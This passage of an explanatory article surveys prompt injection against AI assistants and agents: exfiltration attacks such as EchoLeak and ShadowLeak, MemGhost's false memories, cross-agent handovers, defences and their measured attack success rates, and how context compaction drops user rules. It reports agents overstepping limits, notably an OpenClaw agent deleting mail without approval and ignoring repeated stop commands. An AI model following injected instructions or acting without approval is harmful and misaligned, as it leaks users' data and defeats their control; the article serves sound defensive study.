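The theft depends on three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has a channel through which data can leave. If the developer removed any one of them, the outsider would not get the agreement. Without access to the documents, the assistant would have nothing to send. If it read only mail from colleagues, the outsider's request would never reach it. Without a channel out, the agreement would stay in Ingrid's window.

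The third condition is the hardest to recognise, because an assistant can leak data without a function for sending messages. To display a picture from the web, a program has to request it from an address, which can contain extra text. If the model writes the address of a picture on the outsider's server and adds the agreed prices to the end, the program that displays the answer sends the prices to that server when it requests the picture. A link works the same way once the user clicks on it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. A hostile email made Copilot look up sensitive messages and hide their contents in a link. A researcher reported this to Microsoft in 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

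### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found a version that needed no click and named it EchoLeak. Its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim's researchers sent a Copilot user a single email that got around four protections:

| Protection in Copilot | How the email got around it |
|---|---|
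| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system |
| Code that removes outside links from answers | The code missed a second, equally valid way of writing a link or picture address |
| A browser rule that loads pictures only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address on request |
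| References that show which documents an answer used | The email asked its recipient not to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

The user still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a common office topic, such as leave of absence. Copilot's search could match the email to many questions. Instructions in the email told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context window and put it into a picture's address. When the browser tried to load the picture, it sent the information to the researchers' server.

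Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context. That includes the chat history and any files, emails and Teams messages Copilot had fetched for the current conversation, but not the company's entire archive at once. He also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application of this kind. It was probably the first to work without a click on such a widely used product, but Willison had already seen similar data thefts through links demonstrated in a dozen other products.

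Aim reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack against customers, and Aim knew of no victims.

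Two of the four failures, the missed link format and the Teams address, were ordinary software bugs that a programmer can fix for good. The other two came from the wording of the email. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to remove such links and pictures from incoming outside content. That closes the route EchoLeak used, but a model can still act on a stranger's email and may leak data by another route.

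*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack from the same year that used a different channel. An email with invisible text made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect sensitive data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own network and computers could have missed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no known victims.

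### An attack without theft

The three conditions apply to theft, but an injected instruction can do other damage when some of them are missing. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, published on 6 July 2026, describes MemGhost, a tool that writes emails to attack agents that check a user's inbox (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026). Each email is meant to make the agent save a false note about the user, for example that his daily limit for bank transfers is now $10,000. The attack succeeds if the agent saves the note, doesn't mention it, and relies on it in a later session.

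In 56 test cases, with the agent running in the background, this worked in 87.5% of runs for OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. No data had to leave the computer. The researchers ran the tests in isolation, so they harmed nobody. Each test began with the email already in the inbox, so the rates don't account for spam filters that might have stopped it.

Emails that openly told the agent to save a note and keep quiet about it mostly failed. MemGhost did better because it used a model trained to write the emails, which was rewarded whenever a copy of the agent saved the note without mentioning it. This fits the view that the boundary between instructions and data is statistical, so an attacker can succeed more often by searching for better wording.

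*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports another attack from July. The company Manifold Security found that any browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's mail and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, and its code didn't check whether the click came from a person or another extension. This is also a confused deputy, but the flaw is in ordinary code, and a programmer can fix it by adding the missing check.

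### Tool results, images and other agents

An injected instruction can arrive in any tool result, not only in an email, and a short one can make the agent fetch another result that contains the rest. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Zenity showed several such chains in browsers with built-in agents. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, a calendar invitation sent Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to a website that ran malicious software in the background. Another invitation let the researchers take over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds, because Comet could read and write local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw.

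Images can also carry instructions. A model that accepts images converts them into embeddings and places these in the same sequence as the text. Words in a photographed delivery note can therefore affect the next token much as typed words do, and a filter that scans only an email's text won't find them.

An agent that can write to other people can also pass an instruction on to them. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes how Zenity asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden text on the sign-up page made the agent open the user's WhatsApp account and send every contact an invitation to the same newsletter. The attack would continue only if a contact gave the link to a similar agent, so it would spread more slowly than a computer worm that needs no human action. OpenAI says it has strengthened Atlas since Zenity reported the findings in January 2026.

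In a second demonstration, Zenity got Atlas to put a tablet in an Amazon account's shopping basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from paying. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. SC Media reports instead that Rufus swapped a cheap item for an Xbox. According to Gulf News, this step required no injected text, because Rufus received the request as a normal one from a logged-in customer.

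This kind of handover would be a problem even for a model that always followed its role markers. Suppose Ingrid's assistant passes its summary of the day's mail to an agent that plans the warehouse's shifts. The outsider's sentence entered the first model's context window as a tool result, which should have the lowest priority. If the planning agent's code labels incoming requests as user messages, the sentence now has a user's authority. The second model can't identify it as a stranger's unless the first application's code records the source of each passage and passes that record on.

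## Can training or filtering create the missing boundary?

The software around Ingrid's assistant can identify an email as coming from outside the company, even if the model can't reliably do so from the text. Developers have tried to give the model this information by marking outside text, training the model to rank its sources, and giving marked text different embeddings. Others use a separate program to catch hostile text before it reaches the model.

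An agent that stops work whenever an email looks suspicious is hard to hijack, but it won't tell Ingrid about her delivery. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a defence in three ways: how often the agent carries out the injected task when attacked (the attack success rate), how often it finishes the user's task during an attack, and how often it finishes the user's task when there is no attack.

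### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence changes the untrusted text before the model reads it and explains the change in the system prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper from Microsoft, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all its words, so that "delivery on Thursday" becomes "delivery^on^Thursday".
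- Encoding rewrites the document in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

In each version, the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions in the marked text.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with one particular word and nothing else. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without any defence, it obeyed the instruction in roughly 50% to 60% of cases. A warning in the system prompt hardly helped. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo with datamarking obeyed in 8.0% of cases and GPT-4 with datamarking in 1.0%.

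Datamarking caused no loss on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them because the model decoded the text badly, while GPT-4 handled most of them. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters, since an attacker who learns which symbols end a document can type the same symbols. With datamarking, the application can choose a character that normal text never contains and remove it from incoming documents.

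Those were models from 2023, and later work is less encouraging. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a mark after every eight characters of an email. The marks helped mainly by breaking the injected instruction into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to read it as an instruction. They did less to identify whose text it was. Google's researchers expected the method to work badly against attacks in some other languages.

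He et al. tested delimiters on AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with simulated mail, banking, travel and chat tools. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, delimiters lowered the average success rate of five attacks only from 33.3% to 29.1%. The success rate of an attack that imitates role markers barely changed, from 46.2% to 45.7%. Delimiters are the version of spotlighting that Hines et al. advise against, so datamarking may do better. Microsoft still uses spotlighting, but alongside a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

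### Training a ranking of sources

A system prompt can only include an instruction to distrust marked text, whereas training can change how the model responds to it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system messages over user messages and user messages over tool results.

The researchers used two types of training example. For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different levels of priority. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The researchers also trained a second model to produce hostile web pages, rewarding it whenever its text misled the first.

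Wallace and colleagues found that training raised robustness by up to 63% on their tests, and by up to 34% on types of attack they had left out of training, such as injections through tools other than a web browser. Training did far better than a system prompt that only described the ranking. Scores on general tests stayed about the same, but the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

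For simplicity, they treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile. An assistant trained that way couldn't follow the warehouse's receiving procedure on Ingrid's behalf, because it retrieves the procedure through a search. A finer ranking might distinguish a colleague's document from a stranger's email. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, and notes that earlier published methods used only three or four and treated all violations as equally serious.

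OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b to follow such a ranking. In He and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, five fixed attacks still succeeded against it in 47.3% of cases on average. The researchers had no version of the model without this training for comparison, so the tests don't measure how much the ranking helps.

Better training also makes labelling mistakes more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that even ordinary training data teaches models to trust the higher roles, because in recorded conversations the model nearly always obeys the system prompt. If an application mistakenly gives a passage a higher role, the model gives that passage more influence. For example, if the agent that plans the warehouse's shifts receives a stranger's sentence as a user message, a model trained to rank roles well is more likely to follow it.

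### Reserved separators and different embeddings

*StruQ* (2024) combines training with a small program in front of the model. The application sends its instructions and the untrusted data separately, and the program joins them with reserved separators. It deletes any copy of a separator from the data, so an outsider can't end the data section early. The developers also train the model on examples with stray instructions in the data section, teaching it to answer only the application's instructions.

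*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separators but changes the training. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes the method as preference optimisation. Training uses pairs of answers, one that follows the trusted instruction and one that follows the injected instruction, and makes the first more probable relative to the second.

StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to almost zero. The *SecAlign* paper also tested an automated attack that uses the model's weights to search for effective wording. This attack succeeded in 89% and 97% of cases against two undefended models. StruQ remained vulnerable to it, and the attack's success rate against SecAlign was less than a quarter of its rate against StruQ.

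*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) then tested the released Llama-3 models on more varied tasks. In the original evaluations, this kind of search had succeeded in 4% of cases against *StruQ* and none against *SecAlign*. In the new tests, it succeeded in more than 80% of cases against *StruQ* on both benchmarks and in 72% against *SecAlign* on one benchmark. The *StruQ* model's answers also beat the undefended model's in only 36% of comparisons, where equally good models would each win half.

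Ordinary code can stop an outsider from forging the separators, as it can with role markers, but how much the text between the separators influences the output still depends on training.

Newer versions of this approach do well against fixed attacks, but the model often completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign, a successor to *SecAlign*, reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 13.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. SecOPD trains a model to act on a contaminated document as a teacher model would act on the clean one. It reduced the average attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 17.7% to 0.5%, and the share of tasks completed when not under attack fell from 93.8% to 84.5%.

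A developer who can alter the model can also rotate the embeddings of data tokens, as Zverev and colleagues did. Like datamarking, this marks every token, not only the edges of a document. An attacker can't imitate the rotation by typing. The method made injections less successful but didn't stop them, and later layers still mix information from instructions and data. Customers of a commercial model can't use it because they can't retrain the model.

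### Separate detectors

A detector examines text before or while the agent works and removes whatever looks like an injection. A company can add one without changing its main model. A study by He and colleagues compared several detectors with other defences, using Qwen3-4B, five fixed attacks and 420 AgentDojo tasks for each attack. The last column of the table comes from 97 tasks without an attack.

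| Defence | How it works | Attack succeeded | User's task finished during attack | User's task finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | Puts delimiters around tool results | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies tool results | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
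| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| PIGuard | Classifies tool results | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the agent on varied attacks | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks completely but barely affected others. An attack that imitates tool descriptions succeeded in 31.2% of cases with PromptGuard and in 41.9% without it.

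PromptGuard and PIGuard did not reduce useful work here when there was no attack, but they prevented much of it during attacks because they discard the entire tool result. If Ingrid's search returned three mails together and one contained an injection, she would lose all three, including Halden's confirmation. An outsider could therefore use the detector to keep information from her, even if he couldn't steal anything. MELON checks for actions that the agent would take even without the user's request, since those probably come from the data. It can block legitimate actions that depend on a tool result, and it made tasks take two to three and a half times as long.

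He and colleagues developed PIPETTE themselves, so its place at the bottom of the table needs confirmation by others.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. A trained classifier recognises more than fixed phrases, but how much protection it adds varies widely with its quality. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, its browser assistant, against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

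### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

Many of these results come from tests that replay a fixed list of attacks. Those attacks were often written against different models, and the developers of a defence may have already seen them. A real attacker can study the defence and look for attacks it misses. He et al. distinguish two abilities that researchers often call "adaptive" without separating them: knowing how the defence works, and revising an attack after seeing how the agent responded.

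With SecOPD, fixed attacks succeeded in about 0.5% of cases, but a search program that could try up to 248 versions of an injection per task hijacked the agent in 30% of tasks. Part of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. The search ran on 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

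*PISmith* (2026) found a larger gap on one benchmark with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model trained to resist injections. Every fixed attack failed, but an attacker model trained by trial and error succeeded in 95% of cases when allowed up to ten attempts at each. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

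Adaptive tests take more work, and if they find no successful attack, that may only mean the search was weak. A low attack success rate is therefore informative only when readers also know the attacker's knowledge, number of attempts and computing power.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker agent

Developers also use automated attackers to improve their agents. They reward an attacker model for each injection it writes that works, then train the agent on the successful ones. A more successful attacker might provide better training material.

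He and colleagues tested this by running two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once in 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and tried three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

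The larger collection also gave the weaker agent in two of three further comparisons:

| Model | Training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Rewards | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating correct actions | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitating correct actions | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In the last three rows, the difference is only one or two tasks out of 40. Even the difference in the first row, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, could be due to chance. The study shows that a more successful attacker doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but not that extra attacks generally make agents worse. Both agents in the comparison were trained, so the results aren't a reason for developers to skip the training.

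He and colleagues think that the attackers kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Both attackers had received rewards for variety, but the rewards measured variety in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training an agent on thousands of rewordings of one trick would teach it to resist that trick but leave it exposed to others.

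To measure variety of method, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They then reduced these descriptions to a short list of strategies. For each new injection, another step scored how completely the known strategies explained it. This score, E, runs from zero to one. Their own attacker, part of PIPETTE, earns an extra reward:

r = S × (1 − E)

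S is one if the injection works and zero if it fails. A reworded version of a familiar trick has an E close to one, so it gets almost no reward, while a working attack that uses a new strategy gets nearly the full reward.

PIPETTE's attacker produced 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, the largest collection for that model. Training the model on it with the same reward method reduced the worst hijacking rate to 20.0%. Size alone was therefore not the problem, and the result fits the explanation that variety matters. But the collections also differed in other ways, and nobody has checked the scores for E against human judgement.

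PIPETTE changes the agent's training as well. The agent learns to check in its written reasoning whether a tool result contains instructions, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. The researchers also score every token y that the agent writes after reading an injection:

r(y) = ln [ p(y | told to ignore the injection) / p(y | told to obey it) ]

Suppose a token that begins a harmful tool call has a probability of 2% when the model is warned to ignore the injection and 60% when it is told to obey it. The score is ln(0.02/0.60), or about −3.4, so training makes the token less likely. Tokens that continue Ingrid's task get a positive score. Training can therefore correct the harmful step without discouraging the whole response, which may explain why the agent remained useful.

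On the 40 difficult tasks, the stronger of two search programs, with up to 248 attempts per task, achieved the following success rates:

| Model | Without added training | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with OpenAI's ranking of sources | 92.5% | | 10.0% |

The improvement is large, but the program that rewrote the attacks used a model with only 4 billion weights. He and colleagues say an attacker with more resources may succeed more often. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so they didn't check whether the training had introduced new weaknesses.

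### How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Developers of commercial models now publish some attack success rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark results for several companies' models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* report browser tests. Another VentureBeat article covers coding and graphical desktop control. The tests use different attacks and tasks, so figures are comparable only within the same test.

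| Test and model | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmark, Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Shared benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Shared benchmark, Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Shared benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
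| Graphical desktop, Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Graphical desktop, Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Browser, Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Browser, Claude Opus 5, no safeguards | Not given | 3.7% | The Decoder |
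| Browser, Claude Opus 5, with safeguards | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |

No attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but on a desktop, attacks on the same model succeeded in more than three quarters of cases when the attacker had 200 attempts. A company therefore can't assume that a low attack success rate in one product will hold in another.

Anthropic developed the shared benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, according to TechFeed. It covers 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work broadly. Since the attacks aren't tailored to each model, Opus 5's 2.0% result doesn't measure how well an attacker could do after studying that model and its safeguards.

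Scores on such tests have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan test, strong attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. TechFeed writes that the shared benchmark replaced an older one because Claude models had come close to a perfect score. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the card's agent tests.

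The zero rate in the browser test depends on Auto Mode, a setting that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. The test covers 129 scenarios, too few to rule out a true rate of about 2%. Without these protections, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.93%, which was better than Opus 5's.

OpenAI's results are harder to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat reports that the system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI also gave a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate.

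Outside testers still find attacks that work. The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that attacks in its simulated business tasks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but it isn't testing its own model.

### Is the flaw permanent?

David C considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. In his view, detection, training and marking all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He advises buyers to distrust products that claim to "stop" injection, and thinks an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

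Others think that training and layered safeguards can make successful attacks rare enough. *SecAlign* suggested that its results hint that secure models may be possible, although the later tests weakened that evidence. Boris Cherny of Anthropic makes a stronger claim about current products. Quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he writes that Opus 5's own resistance, combined with detectors and Auto Mode in Claude Code, reduces the attack success rate to about zero.

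Both views can be true, since successful attacks can become rare without becoming impossible. The acceptable success rate depends on the number of attempts and the damage from one success. If a success rate of 0.2% applied to ordinary office mail, an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 assistants would hijack about 20 of them. That may be acceptable if the assistants can only write summaries, but not if they can pay invoices. Controls outside the model, such as designs that fix the permitted tool calls in advance, can reduce the damage even if the success rate stays the same.

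The strongest support for training and filtering would come from a test by outsiders who know the full defence of a current product, can use strong models to write attacks, and have thousands of attempts on many different tasks. If the attacks' success rate stayed very low and the agent still finished its users' work, the case for training and filtering would be much stronger than it is now. PIPETTE's 10% success rate against gpt-oss-20b, after at most 248 attempts per task, is too high for an agent that can spend money.

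David C's view would gain support if such testers again broke defences that had looked nearly perfect, or if models could resist injections only by ignoring useful instructions in documents, such as the warehouse's receiving procedure.

Even a very low attack success rate can't show that complete prevention is possible, because a test covers only the attacks that someone tried. Showing that would require a model design with a guarantee, like the one a database gives, that text in the data section can't change which action the model chooses. Rotated embeddings and separators don't provide this guarantee.

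## What follows from a model that keeps nothing between calls?

A hostile email can influence a model only while its text is in the context window. The call does not change the model's weights, so nothing of the email remains in the model once the call ends. The same is true of everything the user has told it. Applications make up for this by resending, summarising and storing text, and each of these creates its own risks.

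### Two calls in one conversation

Suppose Ingrid asks whether Halden has confirmed Thursday's delivery and adds that the assistant should send nothing without asking her first. It answers that Halden will come at ten and offers to tell the warehouse. She types "Yes, and mention the forklift." Leaving out the calls for the mail search, the application sends the following:

| Part of the sequence | First call | Second call |
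|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions and system prompt | Sent | Sent again |
| Ingrid's question and her rule about sending | Sent | Sent again |
| Halden's mail | Sent | Sent again |
| The model's answer | Produced as output | Sent as input |
| Ingrid's reply about the forklift | Not yet written | Sent for the first time |

If the application sent only the last row, the model would have no record of what Ingrid had agreed to. The chat looks continuous on her screen, but the model processes the transcript from the beginning with each request. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless".

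Providers can store the transcript so that the developer sends only the new message. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and Anthropic is testing message threads that expire five minutes after the last request. The model still has to process the whole transcript for each new message. When a developer links a request to a stored response, OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens as input again.

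Caching a prompt doesn't give the model a memory. OpenAI reuses the processed beginning of a prompt only if the next request starts with exactly the same text, so the cache can't supply a sentence that the application leaves out.

### Altered transcripts

The model can't check a transcript against what really happened, because it has no other record of the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that earlier replies in the history don't have to come from Claude. Developers may write their own, which is useful for showing the model an example of a good answer. Anthropic also tells developers who continue a real conversation to return Claude's reply unchanged, but only honest developers can be expected to follow that instruction.

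Users can alter the transcript when their browser or phone stores it and sends it back with each message. A customer of an online shop could insert a reply in which the shop's assistant promised him a refund, delete the turn in which it refused, or edit a tool result so that an unpaid order appears as paid. The model's next output will probably fit the history it receives. Text that resembles a model's own can be especially effective, as Ye and colleagues found when they added forged reasoning to harmful requests.

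The simplest fix is for the application to keep the transcript on its own server and accept only the newest message from the customer. If the transcript has to stay on the customer's device, the server can sign it and reject any version whose signature doesn't match. The signature has to cover the whole history, because the customer could leave out or reorder messages that were signed separately. Even then, he could send back an older, validly signed version and continue from before the refusal, so the server must at least remember which version is the latest.

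### Agreements in a conversation

When a user tells the assistant to send nothing without asking, it may reply, "I'll always check with you first." That reply makes the model more likely to ask in later calls, as long as the application resends it. But nothing enforces it, and a new session starts without it. If the rule has to hold, the developer must save it as a setting and have code check that setting before running the function that sends messages.

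Ingrid's approvals, by contrast, can last too long. Her "Yes" about the warehouse stays in the transcript, and ten calls later the model may produce a message to someone else as if she had already agreed to it. Code can prevent this by tying each approval to one tool call, including its recipient and text, and accepting the approval only once.

The model doesn't recognise a returning attacker. When an attacker sends an email assistant a second email, the model's weights haven't changed, and the first email is in the context window only if a search happens to return it. The attacker can therefore keep sending emails until one works. The application has to keep track of past attempts, for example by counting blocked tool calls for each sender and holding back further mail from anyone who has caused several.

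### The OpenClaw mailbox

Resending everything gets expensive. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the twentieth call contains 20,000 tokens, and the twenty calls together contain 210,000. An agent that works for hours would also reach the limit of its context window, so before that happens, most applications ask a model to summarise the work so far, discard the transcript and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Afterwards, the model no longer has access to anything the summary left out.

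In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to check her mailbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In a post that Willison quotes, she writes that this had worked well on a "toy inbox", but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". The agent began to clear out old mail and kept going even though she told it to stop three times within about two minutes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reportedly had to shut it down on the computer where it was running.

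Compaction is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is Yue's account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected the cause was a standing instruction for the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but might have missed one and hadn't yet worked that part out. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The accounts of the damage differ too. The database records an attempt to delete her emails, while Windows Central reports that the agent deleted a large part of the inbox.

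Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction can have this effect. They gave an agent built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a similar mailbox and nearly the same instruction. The application summarised the context once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", which prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

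The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. By the published counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, 13 sessions still ended in unapproved deletions, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context window. The 100 sessions combine 20 random starting points with five wordings of the message to continue, so they may be less informative than 100 independent trials. The results show that compaction can cause what Yue described, but not that it did in her case.

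### How often do summaries lose a rule?

Wang and colleagues also placed 15 different rules at the start of long histories and checked which ones survived compaction. The compaction methods kept 17% of the rules on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the prompt and the kind of history. Rules survived more often when the history was short, when they came near its end, or when the user called them important. With one summariser, calling a rule important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%.

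Many of those histories were several conversations joined together, which makes a rule at the beginning easy to overlook. But the researchers also tested 126 rules that real people had written in GitHub issues, using the records of coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report a better result from 44 real sessions with Claude Code, in which the summaries kept 81% of users' 269 instructions. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The two studies used different models, summarisers and rules, so the gap between 28.6% and 81% has no single explanation. Both suggest that users can't rely on a restriction surviving a long session.

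Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: they could not copy the original, use the internet, or derive the new version from the old one. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two, since each summary builds on the one before. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules and those by GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, even though the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist.

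A developer may not notice such losses, because more frequent compaction hardly changed how well the agents did their tasks for the two models with the largest context windows. Salle and colleagues think this is because an agent can reread its own files after compaction, whereas a rule the user typed exists only in the context. They did not find that losing the rules made agents cheat, since cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

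*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a missing rule changes behaviour. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would break it. With the rule in the context window, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

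The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. Three different agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of cases when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote it. A company that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make a reliable agent less safe.

Compaction mostly affected rules specific to one company. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models are trained to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. Chen required very short summaries, so the violation rates are probably higher than in many products. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

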